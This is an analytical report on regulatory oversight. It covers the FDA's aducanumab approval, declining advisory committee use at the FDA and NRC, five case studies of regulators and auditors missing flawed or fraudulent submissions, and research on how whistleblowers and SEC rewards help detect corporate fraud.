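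Three members of the advisory committee resigned within weeks of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The drug's first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had enrolled only people in the early stages. The FDA narrowed the label a month later. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. Several large hospitals declined to use the drug, and sales in 2021 came to $3 million. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in approved studies.

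In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. It said it was changing its priorities and that the decision was unrelated to the drug's safety or effectiveness. The trial meant to settle the question therefore never reported a result.

### Testing the FDA's defence

The FDA correctly pointed out that the committee had never voted on accelerated approval. This matters because accelerated approval has a different legal test from standard approval. The FDA's own council largely agreed with the committee on the question it did answer, but the FDA approved the drug through the accelerated route.

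However, the committee had not considered that question because Dunn had told it the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". Accelerated approval had been on the FDA's list of five options since June 2019, so the agency could have asked the committee about it in November 2020 or reconvened the members the following spring. The FDA's 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's said there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that an effect on such a biomarker would predict a benefit. At a second meeting, the FDA could have asked outside experts whether the evidence had changed.

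The FDA said it had, citing results for two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, some of which came out after the November meeting. Later trials give this argument some support. In September 2022, Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that lecanemab had slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people, and it later received full approval. But two trials of another amyloid antibody, gantenerumab, failed in November 2022. Removing plaque can evidently go along with a benefit, but it doesn't guarantee one, and lecanemab's success doesn't show that aducanumab works.

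The agency could also cite an internal review, finished a week before the approval. The reviewers found no evidence that the agency's contacts with Biogen before the company applied were "anything but appropriate", given how badly patients needed a treatment. FDA policy encourages staff to advise companies, and staff had good reason to investigate why two identical trials disagreed.

The same review was less favourable about what followed, concluding that the joint briefing document was "not an appropriate approach in this instance" and that staff should have taken their disagreement to senior managers earlier. The review relied on incomplete records and interviews with only six staff members. It was carried out by the FDA's Office of Medical Policy, whose director had supported accelerated approval at the April 26 meeting. An outside reviewer might have reached the same conclusion about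 the early contacts, but would have been more credible.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Joseph Daval and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital and Harvard studied the record of the FDA's advisory committees from 2010 to 2021. Their study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that the FDA usually followed votes in favour of a drug but was less likely to follow votes against, according to *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023). KFF Health News reports that the agency followed 97% of the votes in favour and 67% of the votes against. Daval told a conference panel that the FDA approved a drug over its committee's objection about once a year, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*.

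So when the FDA disagrees with its advisers, it is usually more lenient than they are. But the percentages don't show how much the advisers influence its decisions, because FDA staff and committee members look at much of the same evidence and would often agree without talking to each other. The FDA also tends to call meetings about difficult applications, so its agreement rate on ordinary drugs might be higher.

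In 2025 the FDA went against its advisory committees' votes in three of seven cases, according to the investment bank Jefferies. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reports that the FDA approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes and rejected Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. From 2020 to 2024 the FDA had disagreed with 16% of votes. At that rate, three or more disagreements in seven would happen about 9% of the time by chance, so the 2025 count is weak evidence that the FDA has become more willing to overrule its committees. The count also treats a close vote the same as a unanimous one.

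### The fall in meetings

The number of meetings is a clearer measure. It fell from 50 in 2012 to 8 in 2021, according to AJMC. *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022) describes another study by Daval's group, which found that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 59% to 6% between 2011 and 2021. The decline therefore started long before the present administration. Meetings became rarer again in 2025, though sources differ on how much.

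| Source | What it counts | 2025 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferies, in BioSpace | Meetings on drug applications | 7 | Average of 12 a year, 2021–2024 |
| KFF Health News | Meetings from late January to September | 7 | 22 in the same months of 2024 |
| Hawaii Medical Journal | Apparently all FDA committees, full year | 14 | 38 in 2024 |

The last row comes from Hawaii Medical Journal's *FDA Advisory Committees Decline & Biosimilar Rule Changes* (2026). Its total is probably higher because it includes meetings that were not about a drug application, such as those where vaccine advisers choose flu strains for the coming season. KFF Health News doesn't define its count, but the 22 meetings it counted in part of 2024 are too many to fit Jefferies' average, which covers only drug applications. The totals aren't comparable, but each source shows a drop, and the drops range from about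 40% to almost 70%.

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to end committee meetings on individual drugs because they were "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". He thought committees should instead study questions that affect many companies, such as the right endpoint for trials in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. He also considered the meetings redundant now that the FDA publishes its complete response letters, which explain why it has declined to approve a drug.

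The point about endpoints is good, because a committee that settled how to measure a disease could improve every later trial. But the letters are a poor substitute for meetings. Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner, noted that a letter explains a decision after the FDA has made it, while a meeting lets outsiders comment beforehand. And the FDA would not have sent such a letter about aducanumab, because it approved the drug.

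Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner who had sometimes disagreed with committees, said it was extremely useful for the agency's staff to hear from other experts before deciding. He had once suggested that committees might do better to discuss products without voting. Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, pointed out that the FDA often uses committees to help settle disagreements among its own staff.

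In the summer of 2025 the FDA also held two expert panels outside the committee system, one on hormone replacement therapy and one on antidepressants in pregnancy. Critics called them one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group, said the public had no chance to review or comment on the materials for the hormone panel. Makary already wanted to remove a warning from these hormones, and KFF Health News reports that he filled the panel with people who agreed with him. A panel chosen this way can still give useful advice, but it is not an independent check on the official who picked it.

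Tidmarsh partly took back his remarks and resigned in November 2025. The FDA went nine months without an advisory committee meeting on a drug application before the two it scheduled for April 30, 2026, both on AstraZeneca cancer drugs. In BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, the consultant Rob Albarano called it "premature" to treat this as a return to normal, because the FDA's leadership was unstable and it had too few outside experts. Makary has since left too, so the officials who oversaw the pause are gone.

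### A committee required by law

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards got its legal status partly because of a dispute over its advice. In 1956 the committee told the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, that it could not yet be confident that a fast reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission approved construction anyway and withheld the committee's report from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by making the committee permanent, requiring it to review reactor licence applications and making its reports public. Some of the fuel in the reactor, Fermi 1, melted in 1966 after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, but nobody was hurt.

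The law still requires the committee to review every application for a construction permit or operating licence (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026, *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*), so NRC officials can't skip it when they expect criticism. Its members can also follow a design over several years, whereas an FDA committee usually meets for a day and votes on the agency's questions. They followed NuScale's emergency cooling system over several years, and their comments contributed to a design change.

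Bowen and colleagues estimate that the committee's reviews took 3% to 11% of the time needed to license new reactors, before recent efforts to speed them up. They consider this worthwhile for unfamiliar designs, but less so for a design the NRC has already approved. They suggest that Congress let the committee decide which matters deserve its attention and decline reviews it considers unnecessary.

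The government has chosen a different way to reduce the committee's work. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the minimum the law requires and to focus its reviews on "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues, according to NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a rule to do this. It takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the agency receives significant objections by December 17. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

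The rule ends the NRC's own requirement that the committee review every licence renewal, which would affect 85 expected applications. It leaves in place the reviews that Congress requires for new reactors. *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment article that welcomes the change, puts the expected saving at 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 of travel per renewal. Those hours are little more than two weeks of one person's work, on a decision that lets a plant run for another 20 years. Ending the committee's regular reviews of the NRC's safety research would save far more time, 73,100 hours in all.

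Bowen and colleagues had also suggested that the NRC reconsider the requirement for renewals, with which it now has long experience. But the rule moves away from their proposal that the committee choose its own subjects. Until now, the committee could start a study of a safety problem common to many reactors, recommend a new regulation and expect a formal answer from the NRC within 90 days. Under the new rule, it will need the commission's approval to start such a study.

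## Why have reviewers missed flawed submissions?

In a review failure, a regulator or auditor accepts a submission that is false or seriously flawed, usually without realising it. When the FDA approved aducanumab, by contrast, its senior officials knew the objections and overruled them. Investigators have examined five review failures closely enough to establish what evidence the reviewers had, what they missed and how the truth came out.

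### Maine Yankee

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, NRC staff worried that a small pipe break might be more dangerous than a large one. They asked licensees to get an improved model of small breaks approved, then apply it to their plants and send in the results. Maine Yankee submitted its contractor's computer code, RELAP5YA, in January 1983. The NRC approved it six years later, with conditions on how the plant could use it.

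The second step took less than four months. On May 5, 1989, a licensing supervisor at Maine Yankee told the NRC's project manager by telephone that the model was "operational" and that the plant would use it for its next load of fuel. Three days later, the project manager wrote back that this completed the NRC's review. In July, the NRC let the plant raise its power to 2,700 megawatts of heat, based on calculations with an older code.

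The plant did not apply the new code until 1993 and did not submit the resulting analysis for review. It also broke five of the conditions of approval. NRC staff learned of this only after December 4, 1995, when an anonymous letter alleged that the contractor had knowingly done inadequate analyses to support increases in power. An NRC team spent four days at the contractor's headquarters, and in January 1996 the agency ordered the plant back to its original limit of 2,440 megawatts.

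The NRC's inspector general then investigated the agency itself and reached nine conclusions, which Thompson (1997), in *Response to OIG Event Inquiry 96-04S Regarding Maine Yankee*, passed on to the commissioners:

1. Staff had reviewed the code separately from its use at the plant, although they normally reviewed the two together.
2. Nobody at the NRC checked whether the plant was meeting the conditions of approval.
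3. The project manager closed the issue on his own, without a technical review or the usual sign-offs, in a vaguely worded letter.
4. None of the staff who were sent copies of the letter questioned it.
5. The NRC reviewed the status of all its Three Mile Island items during 1989 and missed the mistake again.
6. Project managers did not follow up on promises the plant had made in conversation.
7. The NRC had no formal system for tracking such promises.
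8. It had no policy on keeping notes of conversations with licensees. One former project manager said that he avoided taking notes and destroyed any he took.
9. NRC staff had relied on the licensee throughout to follow the rules, and it had not followed them.

Because of the missing notes, the NRC had to turn to the licensee's files to find out what the licensee had told it.

Patrick Sears, the project manager who had closed the issue, later petitioned the NRC to act against the plant, alleging that the supervisor's telephone statement was false. According to NRC's *Maine Yankee Atomic Power Company; Maine Yankee Atomic Power Station* (1997), he also said that the agency had inspected no computer codes until he did so in 1992, and that managers then told him to stop. In its reply, the NRC did not settle whether the statement was false, but it agreed that code inspections should be more frequent.

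The plant had not hidden everything. For one load of fuel, it told the NRC that it had set its operating limits with the codes its licence specified. Another report it sent to the agency clearly showed that it had used the older small-break code instead, as the NRC acknowledged in its enforcement letter (NRC, 1998). A reviewer could have found the contradiction by comparing the two documents.

The anonymous letter also led to a much wider inspection in 1996, which found a cut wire that would have stopped an emergency cooling pump from starting automatically. The wire had apparently been cut since 1991, but the plant's own tests had not revealed it.

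### Davis-Besse

In early 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around the nozzles in the lid of a reactor vessel. Control rods pass through these nozzles. If a crack goes far enough around one, the pressure can blow the nozzle out and leave a hole in the reactor. That August the NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait.

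FirstEnergy, the licensee of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor in the spring. It argued that workers had looked at the reactor's lid in 1996, 1998 and 2000 and found no sign of leaking nozzles. Reactor water contains boric acid, which leaves a white crust where the water escapes, so a thorough look that found the lid clean would have been fairly good evidence that the nozzles weren't leaking.

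But boric acid had built up on the lid over several refuelling shutdowns, partly from leaks higher up, and covered areas that the workers needed to see. A photograph from April 2000 shows rust-coloured deposits spilling out of the openings around the lid. In its letters to the NRC, the company played down the deposits and overstated how much of the lid the workers had been able to inspect.

NRC staff in Washington were working mainly from these letters and the company's presentations. They had drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year, but agreed instead to let it run until February 16, 2002. The inspection after the shutdown found cracked nozzles. In March, a nozzle moved unexpectedly during repair, and workers cleared away the deposits to see why. They found that boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of steel. Only the vessel's stainless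 steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

The acid had probably been eating into the steel for several years, so the extra weeks of operation added little to the hole. The NRC's mistake was to accept a risk without knowing its size. Its analysts later estimated that the damage, together with other faults at the plant, had created about a 0.6% chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown, which is very high for a reactor.

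The plant stayed closed for two years. In 2005 the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, its largest fine until then. In January 2006 the company reached a $28 million agreement with prosecutors, in which it accepted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries convicted an engineer, Andrew Siemaszko, and a manager, David Geisen, of concealing information from the agency, and both received probation. A third man was acquitted. The NRC had banned Geisen from nuclear work for five years, but its licensing judges overturned the ban because they were not persuaded that he had known the statements were false.

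Inspectors could have checked the claim about the lid much more easily than a reactor calculation. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant, and the company had video recordings of its earlier inspections. Someone only had to compare the letters with the recordings and the plant's own reports on the deposits.

### Hamaoka

A nuclear plant in Japan must withstand the strongest shaking that engineers think its site could experience. They express this as an acceleration in gal, where 980 gal is the acceleration of a falling object. A higher figure means stronger supports and more construction. Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands in the area where seismologists expect a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough. It has been shut since 2011, and the company applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of its reactors.

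One way to estimate the shaking is to simulate how a fault breaks. Some details of the break are random, so each simulation produces a different seismic wave. Chubu told Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) that it had generated 20 waves at random and used the one closest to their average as the "representative wave". In September 2023, after a review of about nine years, the NRA accepted the company's estimate of 1,200 gal, according to AFP's *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks* (2026).

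Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that a panel of outside lawyers concluded that employees had often picked the representative wave first and then chosen 19 others that would make it look average. In other cases they generated many sets of 20 and kept a convenient one. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) reports that the company had a contractor select favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. The panel confirmed false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. It could not judge the other 17 because too few records survived.

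An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can lower the reported value. Suppose each set of 20 waves gives one representative value, and these values are normally distributed with a mean of 1,250 gal and a standard deviation of 50. A company that generates one set will report 1,250 on average, while one that generates 30 sets and picks the lowest will report about 1,150, because the lowest of 30 draws falls on average about two standard deviations below the mean. With 1,500 sets (30,000 waves), the lowest averages about 1,080.

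| Sets generated | Average of the lowest result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 gal |
| 30 | about 1,150 gal |
| 50 | about 1,140 gal |
| 1,500 | about 1,080 gal |

Every wave in the chosen set is a real output of the simulation, and the representative wave is the closest to the set's average. A reviewer could check all 20 waves and repeat the averaging without finding a mistake. The result is misleading because the reviewer never sees the other 29 sets. A sponsor that reports only the best of many analyses misleads the FDA in the same way.

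If the regulator generated ten sets of its own, their average would usually be within about 30 gal of 1,250, and the company's 1,150 would look low. An honest company would get 1,150 or less about once in 44 attempts, so one such result would not prove misconduct. But in 225 assessments, an honest company should get only about five results that low. If most of the company's results were that low, luck could not explain them.

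The NRA had not run such calculations during its review. It learned of the problem from a whistleblower in February 2025 and began questioning Chubu that May. The company then collected and rewrote data for 69 of the 225 assessments, and the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said he suspected a cover-up. The agency suspended its review in December 2025, and Chubu made the matter public the following month.

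Chubu's March 2026 account dated the practice to at least 2018, but the panel concluded that falsification had begun by about 2012. Employees raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them (World Nuclear News, *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units*, 2026). The panel did not link the president or chairman directly to the manipulation, but it found that top managers had harshly reprimanded the team working on the permit for delays, which may have pushed its members into wrongdoing (ABC News, *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data*, 2026). According to a blog post on the findings, the panel's analysis of causes also covered weak internal checks on highly specialised work and features of the system that made misconduct unlikely to come to light (若杉, *浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで*, 2026).

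On September 14, 2026, the company said it would withdraw its applications and that both executives would resign. It hopes to apply again. In November it gave the industry minister an improvement plan and announced action against seven former executives. It will take back half of two years' salary from a former head of nuclear civil engineering (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026)). On December 1, Japanese media reported that NRA staff had rated the case at the most serious of four levels, with a penalty expected before the end of the year (张 (2026), *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua).

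The size of the underestimate is less clear. In a summary given to the government in March, Chubu said it could not confirm how the practice had affected the choice of representative waves (中部電力, *報告の概要*, 2026). The true figure for the shaking might be only slightly above 1,200 gal, or much higher.

Kotaro Tatsumi, a Communist member of Japan's parliament, argued on November 24 that the NRA should run its own calculations to prevent another case. He cited the panel's report as evidence that the staff involved had feared this most and that it would have deterred some of the misconduct. Yamanaka declined, but said the NRA was considering whether to make companies keep important data traceable, according to *規制委が独自解析を/浜岡データ不正 辰巳議員要求/規制委は実施否定* (2026), a report in the Communist Party's newspaper, しんぶん赤旗.

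Traceability would help if it meant a complete log of every simulation, because reviewers could then see how many sets were discarded. But the company would keep that log, and Chubu rewrote data when the NRA started asking questions. A log held by the contractor, or sent to the NRA as the simulations ran, would be harder to alter. The NRA could also do its own calculations, which would not depend on the company's simulation records but would take expert time and could miss a small bias. It could do them for a sample of assessments, without companies knowing in advance which ones.

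### Ketek

Ketek, an antibiotic made by Aventis (later part of Sanofi), appeared to harm the liver in a few patients. In 2001 an FDA advisory committee wanted more evidence on this risk before approval. Aventis quickly ran Study 3014, which compared Ketek with an established antibiotic in more than 24,000 patients at about 1,800 ordinary medical practices. Aventis reported that Ketek carried no greater risk than the other drug.

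Anne Kirkman Campbell, who ran a weight-loss clinic in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled more than 400 patients, the most of any doctor, and received about $400 for each. FDA inspectors visited her in October 2002 and found that she had invented patients and forged signatures on consent forms. They later found serious problems at other sites that had enrolled many patients.

Her patients made up less than 2% of the study, so the FDA could have left them out without changing the total much. The problems at the other sites were more worrying because they suggested that the company's supervision of the study had failed. Fabrication is especially misleading in a study of a rare harm, because nobody will find liver damage in an invented patient. Missing even a few cases through careless follow-up could also make a dangerous drug look as safe as its competitor.

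When the advisory committee met again on January 8, 2003, FDA staff presented Study 3014 without disclosing the inspectors' findings, and the committee voted 11 to 1 for approval. David Ross, a medical officer who had reviewed Ketek's safety for the FDA, described this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. Agency officials later said they could not discuss an ongoing criminal investigation. That was a reason not to name the doctor in public, but they could have left the study out or postponed the meeting rather than present the study as usable evidence.

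Campbell pleaded guilty to fraud in 2003 and went to prison. The FDA approved Ketek in April 2004 and said it had not relied on Study 3014. Instead it used reports of side effects from countries where the drug was already on sale. These reports are weaker evidence, because doctors report only some of the harm they see and nobody knows exactly how many patients took the drug.

In early 2006, doctors in North Carolina described three patients who had severe liver injury after taking Ketek, including one who died. By the end of that year, according to Ross, the drug had been implicated in 53 cases of liver damage. In February 2007 the FDA withdrew its approval for sinusitis and bronchitis, which often get better without antibiotics, but kept it for pneumonia. Sound data from Study 3014 might not have changed the first approval, but they would have given the FDA a better estimate of the risk.

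In this case, the FDA's inspectors found the fraud before the committee met, but staff then failed to pass on their findings.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German card payment processor, was worth more than €20 billion at its peak in 2018. Much of its reported profit came from countries where it had no licence of its own and supposedly worked through partner companies. Wirecard claimed that an outside trustee held its share of the money in bank accounts in Asia. By the end of 2019, these accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, about a quarter of Wirecard's total assets.

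EY audited Wirecard for about ten years and gave it clean opinions up to the 2018 accounts. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2020 that, between 2016 and 2018, EY did not confirm directly with a Singapore bank that it held large sums of Wirecard's cash, although cash is normally one of the easiest things to audit. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard.

Wirecard had chosen the trustee, so he was less independent than he looked. The auditor dealt with the bank through him, although asking the bank directly would have cost almost nothing compared with the rest of the audit. The McKesson & Robbins auditors had made a similar mistake by trusting letters from supposed outsiders.

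The *Financial Times* had been publishing doubts about Wirecard's accounts for years. To answer them, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG for a special audit in October 2019. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether the partner business had produced the profits Wirecard claimed for 2016 to 2018. By then the money had supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines. When EY sought confirmation for the 2019 accounts, both banks replied that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer.

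EY refused to sign the accounts, and Wirecard announced on June 18, 2020, that it could not find the €1.9 billion. Within days the company said the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency on June 25. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed companies and similar clients for two years. EY did eventually uncover the fraud by asking the banks, which it could have done years earlier.

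### Four causes

The five failures have four main causes. Maine Yankee and Hamaoka each involve more than one of them.

| Cause | Cases | A check that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer saw only the results the company had selected | Hamaoka | A complete log of simulations, or the regulator's own |
| The regulator approved a method but didn't check its use | Maine Yankee, Hamaoka | Comparing the plant's calculations with the agreed method |
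| The reviewer relied on the applicant's word | Maine Yankee, Davis-Besse, Hamaoka, Wirecard | Original records, a look at the equipment, or direct contact with the bank |
| Staff did not tell decision-makers about known doubts | Ketek | Giving the committee the inspection findings |

Hidden selection is the hardest of these for an expert reviewer to spot, because the evidence submitted can all be genuine. A more skilled seismologist would have been no more likely to find the fraud by studying Chubu's 20 waves. To detect it, the reviewer has to know how many results the company produced. If the company controls that information, someone else has to produce a result for comparison.

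In the Maine Yankee case, NRC engineers reviewed the code carefully enough to attach detailed conditions. The approval failed because the project manager who then closed the issue did not ask them whether the plant was meeting those conditions. The NRC's July 2026 proposal to review fewer changes to licensees' models would make it more important to check how licensees use those models.

Reliance on the applicant is the most common cause in the table, and it is unavoidable because a reviewer can't verify every statement in a submission. At Davis-Besse and Wirecard, though, the decision rested on one or two claims that an outsider could have checked within days. The claims were that workers had been able to see the lid at Davis-Besse and that a bank held Wirecard's money. A reviewer could start by asking which statement would change the decision if it were false, then check that one at its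 source.

More checking would not have helped in the Ketek case, because the people deciding did not know the evidence was under investigation. Organisations often keep investigations confidential for good legal reasons, but decision-makers then treat unreliable evidence as sound. Similarly, at Chubu, senior managers dismissed two warnings while the NRA was still reviewing the data.

### What known failures can't show

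These five cases can't show how often reviews fail. Investigators wrote about them because the reviews went wrong, and nobody publishes a long inquiry into a submission that a reviewer rejected. For every case like Hamaoka, reviewers may have caught false data from many other companies, or from none. The cases also don't include failures that nobody has discovered.

The way failures come to light affects which causes seem common. An insider who writes to a regulator usually knows about something deliberate, as the informant at Hamaoka did. No insider can report an honest mistake that nobody at the company has noticed. Suppose reviewers miss 100 cases of hidden selection and 100 honest modelling errors, and 20 of the hidden selection cases and two of the modelling errors later become public. Someone who studied the 22 known cases would wrongly conclude that reviewers had missed hidden selection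 ten times as often as modelling errors.

Physical damage also reveals some failures. Workers found the hole at Davis-Besse because a nozzle moved. An underestimate of earthquake shaking might go unnoticed for as long as a plant operates, because the earthquake that would expose it may not come for a century.

Inquiries can also make ordinary weaknesses look like causes. The NRC had no system for tracking promises from any of its plants, yet most of them did not have Maine Yankee's problems. Finding out whether a weakness matters requires looking at other reviews too. An NRC team did some of this in 1996 and found that the agency's earlier reviews of power increases varied widely in scope and depth, but it identified no immediate safety concerns at other plants. The NRC also inspected Vermont Yankee, which used the same version of the code, and fined it $50,000 for leaving a possible equipment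 failure out of its accident analysis.

In *Data Fabrication Found in Formulating the Basic Earthquake Ground Motion* (2026), the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, called for a comprehensive review of past screening. The NRA could estimate how common the problem is by rerunning a random sample of the ground-motion calculations it has accepted from other companies. Without such a sample, it is unclear whether Hamaoka is an isolated case or just the one that had a whistleblower.

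## How much do regulators depend on whistleblowers?

Informants exposed two of these five failures. The NRC learned of Maine Yankee's calculations from an anonymous letter, and Japan's regulator learned about Hamaoka from a tip. The FDA likewise needed Dinesh Thakur's information to catch Ranbaxy. Measuring how much regulators usually rely on insiders, though, requires tracing how each fraud in a large group came to light.

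### Who detects corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied who exposed fraud at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, which the *Journal of Finance* published in 2010. They started with 2,171 lawsuits that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2004, and kept the 501 against companies with at least $750 million in assets. They then removed cases that judges had dismissed, cases that settled for less than $3 million and some special types, such as suits over how banks had allocated new shares. Finally, they dropped companies that seemed to have been unlucky rather than dishonest, which left 216 cases.

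For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who had set off the revelation. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous as Enron's whistleblower, for example, but the study credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*.

| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
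| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators other than the SEC, such as those for the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees therefore detected as many frauds as auditors and the SEC combined. Dyck and colleagues explain this mainly by the effort needed to discover a fraud. A clerk may come across a false invoice during ordinary work, while an SEC lawyer would have to pick that company out of thousands and then find the invoice. Access to inside information raised the chance of detecting a fraud by 15 percentage points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, and the journalists' share rose to 24%, so outsiders seem willing to investigate if the fraud is big enough.

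The 17% could be too low, because an employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist or an analyst. It also doesn't mean that 17% of the frauds would have stayed hidden without employees, since someone else might have found some of them later. The frauds are only alleged, because the companies settled, almost always without admitting anything, so the researchers couldn't separate deliberate fraud from gross negligence. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, and an insider may have known about many of those and kept quiet.

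Regulators' dependence on insiders can also change. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and their share of detections rose from 6% to 24%. The SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%.

### Paying informants

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government, for instance by overcharging Medicare. If the government recovers money, that person gets between 15% and 30% of it. Successful employees in the study collected an average of $46.7 million each. Most false submissions to a safety regulator fit this model less well. A reactor licensee that misleads the NRC, for example, normally takes no money from the government, so there may be nothing to recover.

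The SEC's programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, works through tips instead of lawsuits. Under the rules described in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the informant must volunteer original information before the SEC or certain other bodies ask about the subject. The information can come from the informant's own analysis as well as from inside knowledge. If it leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays the informant 10% to 30% of what it collects.

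Whistleblower awards come from a fund that securities offenders pay into, so they don't reduce what victims receive from a particular case. But an informant whose employer has no money left may get nothing. In one case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to SEC staff, identified witnesses and saved the staff a great deal of time. The SEC granted an award but had collected nothing to pay it from.

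The SEC now presumes that it will pay the full 30% when the largest possible award is $5 million or less and the informant has done nothing wrong. In other cases it weighs how important the information was and how much the informant helped. The SEC's annual report describes four of the 31 cases that earned awards in fiscal 2025, without naming the informants or their employers.

In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people. The year before, it awarded more than $255 million to 47, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. About $98 million of the 2024 total went to two people. Annual totals depend heavily on a few very large cases, so the drop is weak evidence about an ordinary informant's chances of an award. Even so, advocates quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warn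 that people will stop coming forward if the SEC keeps denying awards.

### Do rewards bring in better cases?

The best evidence in the study by Dyck and colleagues comes from healthcare, where informants can use the False Claims Act more often because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in all other industries. The difference was statistically significant and remained after controls for other differences between industries. Healthcare staff may see fraud more easily, for instance because a nurse knows that a billed treatment never took place, but a reward of millions plausibly explains at least part of the gap.

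A reward could also attract people with nothing useful to report. A 2007 draft of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government had improved detection without producing more frivolous suits. That result may not apply to tips, because suing a company takes much more effort than writing to a regulator. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025, after sending more than 14,000 the year before. Tips from everyone else rose from fewer than 11,000 to about 15,000, so the smaller awards had not yet discouraged people from reporting.

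Weak award claims also slow down the good ones. The SEC issued final denials to 275 people in fiscal 2025, almost six for every person it paid. It can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous award claims, and it barred five people that year. It also issued 198 preliminary summary decisions to get through claims faster. But a ban on award claims doesn't stop someone from sending thousands of tips, which staff still have to sort through.

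Companies often object that rewards encourage employees to bypass internal reporting, which denies managers the chance to fix problems early. The SEC doesn't require informants to report internally first, but it may increase their award if they do. It can also reduce the award of anyone who interferes with the company's reporting system, though it made no such reductions in fiscal 2025. This is weak evidence against the objection, because employees can bypass the system without interfering with it. The better reply is that internal reporting often fails. Chubu's senior managers dismissed two warnings about the Hamaoka data, and Ranbaxy's head of research resigned after failing to persuade the directors to act.

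An informant may also wait for a fraud to grow, because a larger penalty means a larger award. The SEC therefore reduces awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in fiscal 2025. It reduced four more awards because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Excluding such people completely would be a mistake, since those who helped commit a fraud often know the most about it.

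### What it costs to speak up

Dyck and colleagues found that in 45% of the cases employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82% alleged that their employer had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their job. These are the employees' own claims, and newspapers may be more interested in whistleblowers who suffer for speaking up. But the figures also leave out people who stayed silent, probably because they expected even worse treatment.

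SEC whistleblower awards are a weak incentive to report a small fraud, and no incentive if the penalty is less than $1 million. As a rough calculation, suppose an accountant expects that reporting her employer will cost her $600,000 in lost earnings. In fiscal 2025, the SEC made final decisions on award claims from 323 people and granted awards to 48 of them, about 15%. If she has the same chance, she needs an award of at least $4 million to break even on average. Awards are at most 30% of what the company pays, so it would have to pay more than $13 million. Her real chances may be much better, because the 275 denials include claims with little evidence behind them, and she may also care about things other than money.

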